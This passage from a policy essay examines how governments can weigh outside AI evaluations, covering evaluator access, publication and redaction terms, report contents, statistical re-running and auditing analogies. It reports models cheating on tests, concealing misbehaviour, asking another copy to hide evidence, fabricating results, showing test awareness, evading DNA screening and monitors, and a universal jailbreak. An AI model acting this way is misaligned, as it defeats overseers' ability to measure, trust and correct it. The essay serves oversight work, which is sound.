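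Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a private worry about a model might prefer to say nothing. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally, which may allow them to publish it.

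The restrictions would matter less if OpenAI's staff felt safe talking to evaluators, but a dispute in October may have made them more cautious. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

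The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job, but that OpenAI objected to the manner of those communications. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After OpenAI announced the pilot in November, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

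An official outside the company can't tell which account of the dismissals is right. A developer needs rules about confidential information, and an employee could break them while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But the dismissals could make staff more guarded either way. Even if the researchers broke clear rules, an employee who is unsure of the limits might decide it is safest to say nothing. Employees have an even stronger reason to hold back if OpenAI punished the researchers for being too frank with METR.

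Before relying on interviews with OpenAI employees, a government should ask who chose them, whether a manager was present, and whether the company had told staff in writing what they could discuss. It can also check which findings depend on the interviews. If Apollo Research finds an attempt at subversion in OpenAI's logs, that finding doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. But if Apollo reports that no employee mentioned a similar incident, the people who knew of one might not have been on the list of approved interviewees.

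## Checking who controlled what was published

Even an evaluator with all the access it needs may not be free to disclose what it finds. While METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. Some people took it for an auditor, but *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that METR had not audited either model and had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs". There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release a model. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that the testers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version it released.

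Evaluators have since won better terms, but these still differ between developers, and sometimes between two accounts of the same test. An official has to find out who had final control over the content of each report.

### From a summary to free publication

Publication arrangements range from almost complete control by the developer to none:

| Arrangement | What a reader can infer | What a reader can't tell |
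|---|---|---|
| The developer summarises the work in its own system card | The developer was willing to publish these findings | Whether the evaluator found anything else, or would describe the results this way |
| The evaluator writes a report, but the developer has a veto | The evaluator stands behind the text | Whether the developer has blocked other reports |
| The developer has a redaction right | The remaining findings are the evaluator's own | Whether the missing parts would change the conclusion |
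| The developer has a redaction right, and the evaluator has a right to describe limits | How much the missing parts matter, in the evaluator's opinion | What the missing parts contain |
| The evaluator publishes freely | Any omission was the evaluator's choice | Whether it held something back to protect its access |

In practice, control over publication matters mainly for interpreting omissions. Suppose a system card describes an outside evaluator's tests and doesn't mention deception. The evaluator may have looked for deception and found none, or it may not have looked. If the developer wrote the description, it may also have left out a finding of deception. An official can largely dismiss that last possibility if the evaluator publishes freely, or if it has the right to describe limits and reports that nothing important is missing.

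A veto can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator that wants to publish may cut a disputed paragraph to avoid a veto. Readers also can't see when a developer has used its veto, so an official who has read five favourable reports doesn't know whether a sixth was blocked. If the developer can only redact, it can't stop the whole report, and the evaluator can mark where text was removed. The Illinois audits will work roughly this way, with the developer justifying its redactions.

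Evaluators usually have the most freedom to publish where they have the least access, as with SecureBio's BioTIER tests of released models.

A single developer may use several of these arrangements at once. OpenAI reported four in a survey of developers published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. Evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran on a released model, but needed approval to publish results from before the release. For system cards, OpenAI used either agreed excerpts or its own summaries. It showed evaluators the summaries beforehand but kept "the final say".

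Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also selected four arrangements, including a commitment to reproduce an evaluator's report without redactions. But it declined to name its evaluators, so an official can't ask them whether the company kept that commitment.

### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with pre-release assessors. The contracts allow an assessor to use its work in research and academic publications if the use isn't commercial, reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's permission, and has OpenAI's written approval.

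The definition of confidential information gives OpenAI a veto over most pre-release findings. It covers any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, everything that model produces, and any work the assessor created by using it. Each version of a model counts separately, so an assessor still needs permission to discuss earlier versions after OpenAI releases the final one. If SecureBio's contract has these terms, SecureBio needed permission to publish the low refusal rate of the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was apparently willing to allow publication of an unflattering result, at least once it had fixed the problem.

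The contract itself is also confidential, so an assessor may need permission even to show an official the terms it worked under.

In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't cover noncommercial research on generally available versions of OpenAI's technology. An assessor may disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A government with the right legal powers could therefore obtain findings that an assessor isn't otherwise free to share.

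OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check can be useful because the developer may notice that a tester used the wrong setting. But the two sides sometimes disagree about the facts. For example, when a model exploits a loophole in a task, the evaluator may call it cheating, while the developer may think the model followed its instructions too eagerly.

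According to METR (2026), OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

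This helpful disclosure supports trusting what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. If METR published nothing about another OpenAI model, though, the disclosure gives much less assurance that METR found no problems. An informal understanding depends on the goodwill of the people who reached it, and they might be less accommodating about a finding that could delay a major release.

### The terms of OpenAI's November 2026 pilot

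OpenAI's embedded assessors have negotiated better terms than those in the 2025 excerpts. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training and one on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

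That protection is weaker than it sounds, because an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will nearly always contain non-public information, so OpenAI would seldom need to object to the finding itself. Apollo Research's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions will probably help readers more. Apollo calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. If OpenAI removed the logs behind a claim that a model had tried to disable its monitoring, Apollo could at least tell readers that they could no longer check the claim.

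Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitor's records. If it found no record and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears about problems that only its employees can describe.

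Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the pilot includes at least one such model. If that model deceived people more often than the released ones, the public report would contain only the better results. Transluce can disclose that the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and an official should check for that statement before being reassured by the report.

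The agreement lets OpenAI "request" redactions, which leaves open what happens if Transluce refuses. Transluce can take disputes over redactions, like those over access, to the Safety and Security Committee, but the agreement names nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation who could settle them. NPR reported the company's position more bluntly, saying that assessors have the right to publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

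The committee will also receive a complete, unredacted version of Transluce's findings, so OpenAI's management can't keep a bad result from its overseers. A government still won't know what the committee read or whether it acted.

OpenAI can also affect when findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles for outside assessments would give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. OpenAI's rules for the pilot likewise provide for "responsible disclosure periods". Security researchers often allow such delays to stop attackers from exploiting a flaw before it is fixed. But a report may then come out too late to help a government decide what to do about a new model. Officials should ask when the evaluator reached its conclusions as well as when it published them.

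### One system card and the reports behind it

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026, the same day METR published its report. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. The card's section on METR's evaluation links to the full report and labels the text as OpenAI's own summary, so readers can compare the two.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model repeatedly cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

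| METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|
| Cheating made the measurement unreliable | Kept |
| The model would not enable fully automated AI research | Kept |
| METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software | Shortened to an "unusually high" rate |
| The three estimates and their margins of error | Left out |
| Examples of the cheating | Left out, apart from a general definition |
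| The model concealed misbehaviour, and in some incidents tried to get another copy to hide evidence | Left out |
| OpenAI's detection and reporting of this behaviour is reassuring | Left out |
| Future models that seem better behaved may have learned to evade detection | Left out |
| OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions | Left out |

OpenAI also added its own explanation, that the cheating may result from better instruction following and from training the model to be persistent. METR had mentioned only that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI introduces its explanation with "We believe", but because it appears in a summary of METR's report, a hurried reader could easily attribute it to METR.

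OpenAI's summary reads more like ordinary condensing than concealment, because the omissions don't all flatter the company. OpenAI left out METR's praise for its monitoring, which took up "a solid chunk" of METR's brief report, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI also discloses elsewhere in the card that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results during internal use.

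Even so, an official who read only OpenAI's summary would miss the warning about future models. METR added that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. This directly affects how far a government should rely on the next such report.

Both texts make clear that METR's conclusion about automated research relied partly on results that OpenAI had supplied. METR's own measurement had failed, so officials should treat the conclusion as an expert interpretation of the developer's evidence.

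OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work on the same model is fuller. It gives the main benchmark scores and SecureBio's conclusion that the model could provide "substantial uplift to some actors". But it omits two worrying findings from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. With OpenAI's filters off, the model sometimes included hazardous information in its answers, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. The model also refused only 66% of high-risk prompts on BioTIER, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%.

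OpenAI may have had a good reason to omit the BioTIER result, because SecureBio ran that test after the limited release and OpenAI may not have received the result in time. OpenAI also left out the favourable finding that the launch candidate had refused outright to help evade DNA screening. The card instead reports OpenAI's own test, in which the model avoided unsafe answers to about 94% of the most severe biology requests. This is compatible with SecureBio's 66%, since the prompts differed and a model can answer safely without refusing. But the 66% gives an official a much stronger reason to test the safeguards.

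Readers have almost nothing to compare with OpenAI's account of Apollo Research's tests. Apollo's *Scheming research* gives its key finding on GPT-5.6 Sol in one sentence, which is nearly identical to a sentence in OpenAI's card. The details come from OpenAI, such as that the model mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be undergoing an alignment test, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI did include the important caveat that the model may just be hiding its awareness better.

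Even one sentence from an evaluator can be useful. Apollo's entry for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, says only that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment", which is enough to stop readers from assuming that Apollo had cleared the model.

OpenAI's card also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Officials in other governments could ask the institute for the results instead of relying on OpenAI's account of them.

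### Reasons to redact

Some findings would be dangerous to publish in full. SecureBio reported in OpenAI's system card that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals reliably found a way past a commercial DNA screening system, but it didn't describe the method. OpenAI reported in the same card that Irregular's tests had uncovered previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a common mobile operating system. It didn't name either product, because that could have helped attackers find the flaws. OpenAI also left some scenarios for novel biological threats out of the card, but shared them with selected outside experts.

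Protecting trade secrets is a less urgent but still fair reason for cuts. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property. It also values developers' ability to share technical details in confidence. A developer that expected an evaluator to publish everything would share less, which would weaken the evaluator's conclusions. Security can also justify cuts, because a precise account of how a company monitors its AI agents could help someone, or conceivably a model, evade the monitoring.

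These reasons usually justify removing the details of a finding but not the finding itself. SecureBio could report that the model evaded the screening system on the large majority of attempts, and that the method would be inconvenient in practice, without giving anyone instructions. When a developer removes a result entirely, an official should ask why a general description would not have been safe enough. Sometimes the developer will have a good answer, since just knowing that a particular attack works may help an attacker.

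### Cotra's case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where she thinks the science is too immature for anyone to verify a developer's claims neatly. Companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

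Under those conditions, an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on its judgment. Cotra accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't think they should have to trust them to make the right call on hard scientific questions. If they can see the evidence, they can form their own view. She expects three benefits:

- Developers would learn from one another's safety work. They mostly do this through public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult.
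- Scientists outside the companies could contribute. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have less to gain from fast development.
- Readers could tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

The last benefit matters most to a government choosing which evaluators to rely on. If an evaluator publishes only its verdicts, the government can't easily judge its work except by waiting to see which verdicts turn out to be wrong.

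Cotra concedes that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and developers need some redactions to protect intellectual property. METR's Hugging Face report explained its methods but didn't include its prompts or code. Cotra's argument is also stronger for loss of control than for biological weapons, where the evidence that would persuade an outside scientist might also help an attacker.

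### A confidential report to government

A government could ask to see the unredacted report in confidence. Much of the case for redaction would then no longer apply, because governments already handle secrets about weapons and security flaws, and they sometimes need details that the public shouldn't have. For example, officials responsible for DNA screening would want to know exactly how GPT-5.6 Sol got past it.

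A confidential report wouldn't provide most of the benefits Cotra argues for. Other developers and outside scientists would learn nothing from it. Officials with suitably skilled staff could use it to judge the evaluator, but everyone else would have to trust the government's judgment instead of the evaluator's. The government would also struggle to defend its decision in public if the deciding evidence was secret.

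Developers may also resist. A company might accept its own government reading about its training methods but object to a foreign government reading about them. It might also give evaluators less access if it knew that a regulator would read everything. Anthropic has redacted some of METR's work too, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

A government should therefore ask for both the full report and a public version. The public version should contain every main conclusion and mark each redaction. Officials who had read both could then say publicly whether the redactions were misleading. That would help outsiders, who otherwise have only the evaluator's description of what is missing.

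For Transluce's pilot, OpenAI would have little extra work, because the Safety and Security Committee is already due to receive an unredacted version. Transluce probably can't share a copy without OpenAI's permission, so a government would have to ask OpenAI for it or use a legal power to obtain it. If OpenAI refused, officials could still rely on conclusions whose evidence wasn't redacted, but they would need to do their own work wherever a conclusion depended on redacted material.

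## Checking the technical evidence and re-running part of it

An official who has the full report, with nothing important redacted, still has to check whether its findings are right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators can unknowingly test a degraded copy of a model, for instance if the company serving it has compressed it or set up the prompt format incorrectly. Even a fully independent evaluator could make this mistake and report that a model is less capable than it is.

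An evaluator with a conflict of interest may still provide evidence good enough for someone else to check. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, on a scale from zero to two, for how fully they disclosed their methods and context. Google DeepMind's paper on its own Gemini 1.5 models had the highest average, 1.44, while METR's report on OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.78. The scores show that readers had more information for checking Google's tests, not that the tests were better.

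Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the same problem for evaluators whom AI companies have promised access, along with the question of how to make sure their results are useful. METR, for example, had enough access to test GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't produce a robust time horizon because the model cheated. The details METR published about the cheating are still usable evidence. Access produces evidence only if the evaluator records what it did in enough detail for someone else to challenge it.

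### What the report should contain

*Audit Cards* and the network's guidance both set out what evaluators should disclose. So do ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI safety institute wrote for Canada's innovation department (ISED), and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Between them, they cover nine things that an official needs to know:

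| Item | What the evaluator should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, who served it and its settings | The finding describes a model that nobody uses |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on or off, and any attempts to get round them | A reader credits the model with a filter's refusals |
| Tools and surrounding software | What the model could use, and the program that ran it | A poor setup hides an ability |
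| Effort to draw out abilities | Prompts tried, computing used, time and cost | A low score reflects a small budget |
| Number of runs | Attempts per task, and how the evaluator combined them | One lucky or unlucky attempt decides a result |
| Scoring | The marking rules, and how often people checked an automated marker | The marker makes the same mistake throughout |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals or standard errors | A chance difference looks real |
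| Awareness of the test | How often the model showed signs of it, and how the evaluator looked | Good behaviour may be a performance |
| Gaps | Versions, threats and functions that the evaluator left out | A reader takes silence for a clean result |

An evaluation report is hard to interpret if it doesn't say which version of the model was tested. Apollo Research compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from one of OpenAI's o3 training runs. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early checkpoint sided with its grader over the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Confirming that the tested checkpoint closely matches the released one is also hard, according to a forum post, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. An official should ask the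 developer to confirm the match in writing.

The effort put into a test can change its result just as much. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models had to attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens of text improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still climbing at the highest budget. A score that is still climbing when the budget runs out is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the report should present it as one.

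The score will also be too high if the evaluator adjusts its prompts using the same questions it reports results on. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities, and recommends setting aside 20% to 30% of the questions for the final measurement.

Scoring deserves a close look when a model can cheat. METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting loopholes, and removing those cut the estimate to about 6 hours. An official who had only the final number couldn't tell how much it depended on the reviewers' judgement.

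Signs of test awareness can also weaken a reassuring result. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model answered correctly anyway, so it didn't seem to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control samples. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the scores alone suggest, and readers know this only because Apollo examined the reasoning and reported what it found.

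Many reports have left out important items. Of the 20 that Staufer and colleagues examined, 7 described the evaluators' access and resources, and only 3 covered how the evaluators were selected or any conflicts of interest. The sample includes both developers' own reports and reports by outsiders, and it ends in early 2025, before AEF-1, so current reports may well be more complete.

Even a complete report may not support the claim that someone makes from it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what the evaluator tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. Comparisons between models can raise the same problem. METR runs many models through the same few setups so that readers can compare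 their scores, but a shared setup may suit some models badly, so a model's score may understate what it can do.

### Where OpenAI's guidance differs

OpenAI's playbook for evaluators who test models like its own is more useful on AI agents than the network's document, which leaves agents for later work. OpenAI asks these evaluators to report the number of attempts, the running time and, where possible, the expected cost of each success. Cost matters because an attack that works once in 50 tries is still dangerous if each try costs a dollar.

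OpenAI's list of details for future standards omits confidence intervals, conflicts of interest and logs. ISED wants confidence intervals in almost every evaluation and treats disclosure of conflicts as part of the minimum. The network also wants evaluators to keep full logs, including the model's inputs and outputs and the automated marker's decisions, together with an identifier for the exact code. An evaluator could therefore provide everything on OpenAI's list without giving a government enough information to check its calculations or identify conflicts of interest.

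OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline capability test through Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible minimum for an OpenAI model, since users may work through Codex and a cruder setup could hide what the model can do. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a common setup for comparing different companies' models, which is more questionable because Codex may suit OpenAI's models best. A government comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's should want results from a second setup that neither company made.

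Neither OpenAI nor the network gives guidance on testing propensities such as deception. OpenAI says more work is needed on how the software around a model affects such tests. Officials therefore have the least guidance for checking reports like Apollo Research's on scheming, and should rely more on reading the transcripts.

ISED's paper gives them grounds to ask for those transcripts. It says that evaluators should keep dangerous material and successful attack methods from the public but could share them securely with government institutions. If even that is too risky, evaluators can describe how they built and validated their questions and supply a few artificial examples.

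### Re-running a sample

A government that has the logs can start by re-marking some of the saved answers. This takes little work, requires no access to the model and can reveal cheating or a faulty marker. It can't show whether the logs are genuine or whether the model would give the same answers again. To check those things, the government needs to run some of the tests again, which is called re-performance.

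Suppose an evaluator reports the results of 200 tasks, 10 of them wrongly, and the government re-runs 30 tasks chosen at random. Consider the 10 wrong results one at a time. The first escapes the sample if it is among the 170 tasks that the government didn't choose, which has a probability of 170/200. If it escapes, the second does so with a probability of 169/199, and so on. The probability that all 10 escape is

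(170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19.

The government therefore has about an 81% chance of re-running at least one wrongly reported task. The chance depends heavily on how many results are wrong:

| Wrong results among 200 | Chance of finding at least one with 30 re-runs | With 60 re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 56% | 84% |
| 10 | 81% | 97% |
| 20 | 97% | More than 99% |

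Re-running a sample of 30 results is likely to expose widespread error but could easily miss a single false result. Even if the sample contains no errors, many of the other results could be wrong. If 17 of the 200 results were wrong, 30 re-runs would still miss them all more than 5% of the time. So if the whole report depends on a few results, the government should re-run all of those and sample the rest. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) recounts similar advice from France's AI evaluation institute, which recommends that evaluators with limited resources start from the decision and work out which results would change it.

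The 81% figure assumes that the government chooses the tasks at random and that the evaluator can't predict which ones, as with the surprise visits in Gujarat. It also assumes that the government has the same model version, tasks and software as the evaluator, and that re-running a wrongly reported task always exposes the error.

A re-run usually won't reproduce the original results exactly, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Setting the temperature (the setting that controls deliberate randomness in a model's answers) to zero doesn't fully prevent this, since results can still vary with how the provider groups requests for processing.

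Suppose the model passes each task 90% of the time. Two runs of the same task will then give different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In 30 re-runs, the government should expect about five disagreements even if the evaluator reported everything correctly. The 10 wrong results in the example would add only one or two wrongly reported tasks to the sample. An official who treated every disagreement as a reporting error would therefore accuse many honest evaluators.

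A re-run can also miss an error by chance. If the evaluator recorded a failure as a pass, the model might happen to pass when the government re-runs the task. If each re-run of a wrongly reported task exposes the error only 70% of the time, the chance of exposing at least one error falls from 81% to about 68%.

The direction of the disagreements helps to separate bias from noise. When the government samples from all the results, noise should turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes. If all five of five disagreements make the model look more dangerous than the evaluator reported, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 32. This test doesn't work if the government re-runs only the tasks that the model reportedly failed, because then every disagreement must turn a failure into a pass.

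Running each sampled task several times also helps, because an average varies less than a single pass or failure. The government then needs the right margin of error for comparing averages. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. That interval describes how the score might change with a different set of similar questions. A re-run of the same questions should usually score closer to 83%, so accepting anything from 74% to 89% would be too lenient. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) offers methods for separating the sources of variation and estimating how hard each question is.

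Another drawback of re-running private questions is that a developer serving the model can normally see them and might train later models on them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to avoid this. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, each ran private prompts on a Gemini model inside secure hardware. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. But MINT Research reports that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of the code and that Google's own services helped verify that the hardware was secure. The model was also small enough to fit on one chip, so the pilot didn't show that the method works for the largest models.

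### What a second run can't reveal

Re-running tests checks whether the evaluator reported them correctly. If the evaluator chose the wrong threat, a second run will only reproduce an irrelevant result. For example, a model's score at breaking into websites may be weak evidence of whether it could help someone sabotage a power station. People who know about power stations have to judge whether the test is relevant, and they can do so by reading the task descriptions before anyone spends money on re-runs.

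Repeating a weak test also repeats its weaknesses. A government that re-ran the cyberattack test with 10 million tokens would confirm the lower scores without finding out what the model could do with 100 million. Safeguard tests have the same problem. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the harmful cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build software that applied it automatically throughout long conversations. If an outside evaluator had tried only simple prompts, re-running those prompts would have made the safeguards look sound. A government should therefore devote part of its effort to harder versions of the tests, with more tokens or a more determined attacker.

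A second run does not solve the problem of test awareness either, since the model may recognise both tests. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that models and their developers learn what evaluators look for, so that a model "performs for the test" and may behave differently in use. Both runs could therefore give the same misleading result.

Some findings can't be repeated. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* discusses the incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing them but points out that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. A government has to rely on records and interviews for such events.

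A successful re-run can also go out of date. The Anthropic model whose BioTIER score for harmless questions jumped in November 2026 was already on the market, so an earlier re-run would have confirmed a figure that soon stopped being true. Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to state in advance what would make a report obsolete, such as substantial further training, a changed component or a new use for the model. None of the 20 reports they examined did so. Until evaluators do this, a government can list such changes itself when it accepts a finding and require the developer to notify it if any of them occur.

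## Deciding how much weight the findings can carry

The four checks will often give conflicting results. An evaluator may take no money from the developer but have had only a week with the model. Another may have spent months inside the company under a contract that lets the company cut material from the report. Financial auditors face a similar problem whenever they use someone else's work, and American regulators have written detailed rules for it.

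### How auditors use other people's work

Auditors often need figures they can't work out themselves. The auditor of an oil company, for example, may need an engineer's estimate of how much oil is left in the ground. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. Its *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains that different standards apply depending on whether the engineer works for the company or for the auditor.

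If the oil company employs or has hired the engineer, the auditor follows an appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1105*. The auditor assesses the engineer's skill and whether the company could significantly affect the engineer's judgements, for instance through money, ownership, family ties or contractual rights. The auditor then tests the data the company supplied and considers whether the engineer's assumptions and methods were reasonable. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence when the company has more influence over the engineer, the engineer is less skilled, the audit depends more heavily on the estimate, or the risk of a serious error in the accounts is higher.

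If the auditor hired the engineer from outside, the PCAOB's *AS 1210* applies. The auditor sets the task but must still check the engineer's ties to the oil company. If those ties affect the engineer's objectivity, the auditor must do extra checks or hire someone else. An engineer with little objectivity gets the same scrutiny as one the oil company hired. By the same reasoning, a government that paid Accenture to evaluate Claude would still have to allow for Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

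Under *AS 1210*, an auditor can use a specialist with a conflict of interest if it checks the work more thoroughly, but it shouldn't use one who lacks the necessary ability. This makes sense for AI evaluation too, because a government can check a competent test for bias, but a badly designed test may produce no useful results to check.

Developer-arranged evaluators resemble the specialist engineer hired by the oil company, even when they work for free. The PCAOB counts contractual rights as a possible source of influence, and OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would surely qualify. But the engineer helps the company prepare its accounts, while METR is supposed to scrutinise OpenAI, so in that respect METR is more like a second auditor.

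But the rules for second auditors would exclude too much evidence. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office wrote with the federal inspectors general, covers audits in which different auditors examine different parts of an organisation. The lead auditor can use the other auditors' work only if those auditors are independent. Few AI evaluators could be sure of passing that test, and a government that applied it strictly would have to ignore the work of most people who have seen unreleased models. The rules for a company's specialist let an official use such evidence but require more checking.

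### How much to check

The PCAOB doesn't expect an auditor to duplicate a specialist's work, the trade publication CFO Dive reported. GAO's manual is stricter about internal auditors, who work for the management of the organisation under audit. Under the manual, the outside auditor should re-perform some of their work, and can concentrate on areas that involved more judgement or carry more risk. The outside auditor should also do more of the work itself when the internal auditors are less objective or less competent, and shouldn't use their work as evidence at all if their position in the organisation doesn't adequately protect their objectivity.

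Attacking a model's safeguards takes much more judgement than marking a multiple-choice virology exam, so a government that can repeat only one of the two should usually repeat the attack.

GAO also tells auditors to consider all the outside work they rely on as a whole and ask whether they are still sufficiently involved in the audit. A government could easily neglect this step, because an official might have a good reason to accept each of ten outside findings and only later notice that the government had tested nothing itself.

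GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) covers a wider range of work, including audits of how well public programmes perform. GAO says the current edition applies to those audits if they began on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who wants to use another auditor's work must get evidence of that auditor's qualifications and independence, and decide whether the scope, quality and timing of the work suit the new purpose. To decide, the auditor can read the report and supporting documents, or test some of the work. The auditor should check more when the work matters more to their conclusions.

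GAO holds that a large volume of evidence doesn't make up for poor relevance or reliability, so ten tests that a model recognised as tests are a weak substitute for one that it didn't recognise. GAO also considers testimony more reliable when people can speak freely, which is a reason to give less weight to interviews with employees whom a developer chose in advance.

All these rules require more checking when the source is less objective and when a mistake would matter more. They also allow options in between accepting a report and rejecting it. An auditor with serious doubts about another auditor can review the documents more closely, run extra tests, ask for different staff, divide up the work, or treat the other auditor's work as though the audited organisation had prepared it. An official could likewise treat a compromised AI evaluation as the developer's own testing, which is still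 evidence but not an independent assessment.

### Four levels of assurance

Audit rules don't specify how much confidence officials can justify from a few weeks of AI testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These differ from the similarly named access levels, AL1 to AL3, that Charnock and colleagues proposed. An AAL covers the whole audit, including how long it lasts, who does it and what the auditors have to take on trust.

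| Level | What the auditors do | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, with its safety filters on and off, and read some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months examining models and company practices, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't deceiving them | $1 million or more |
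| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and the right to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
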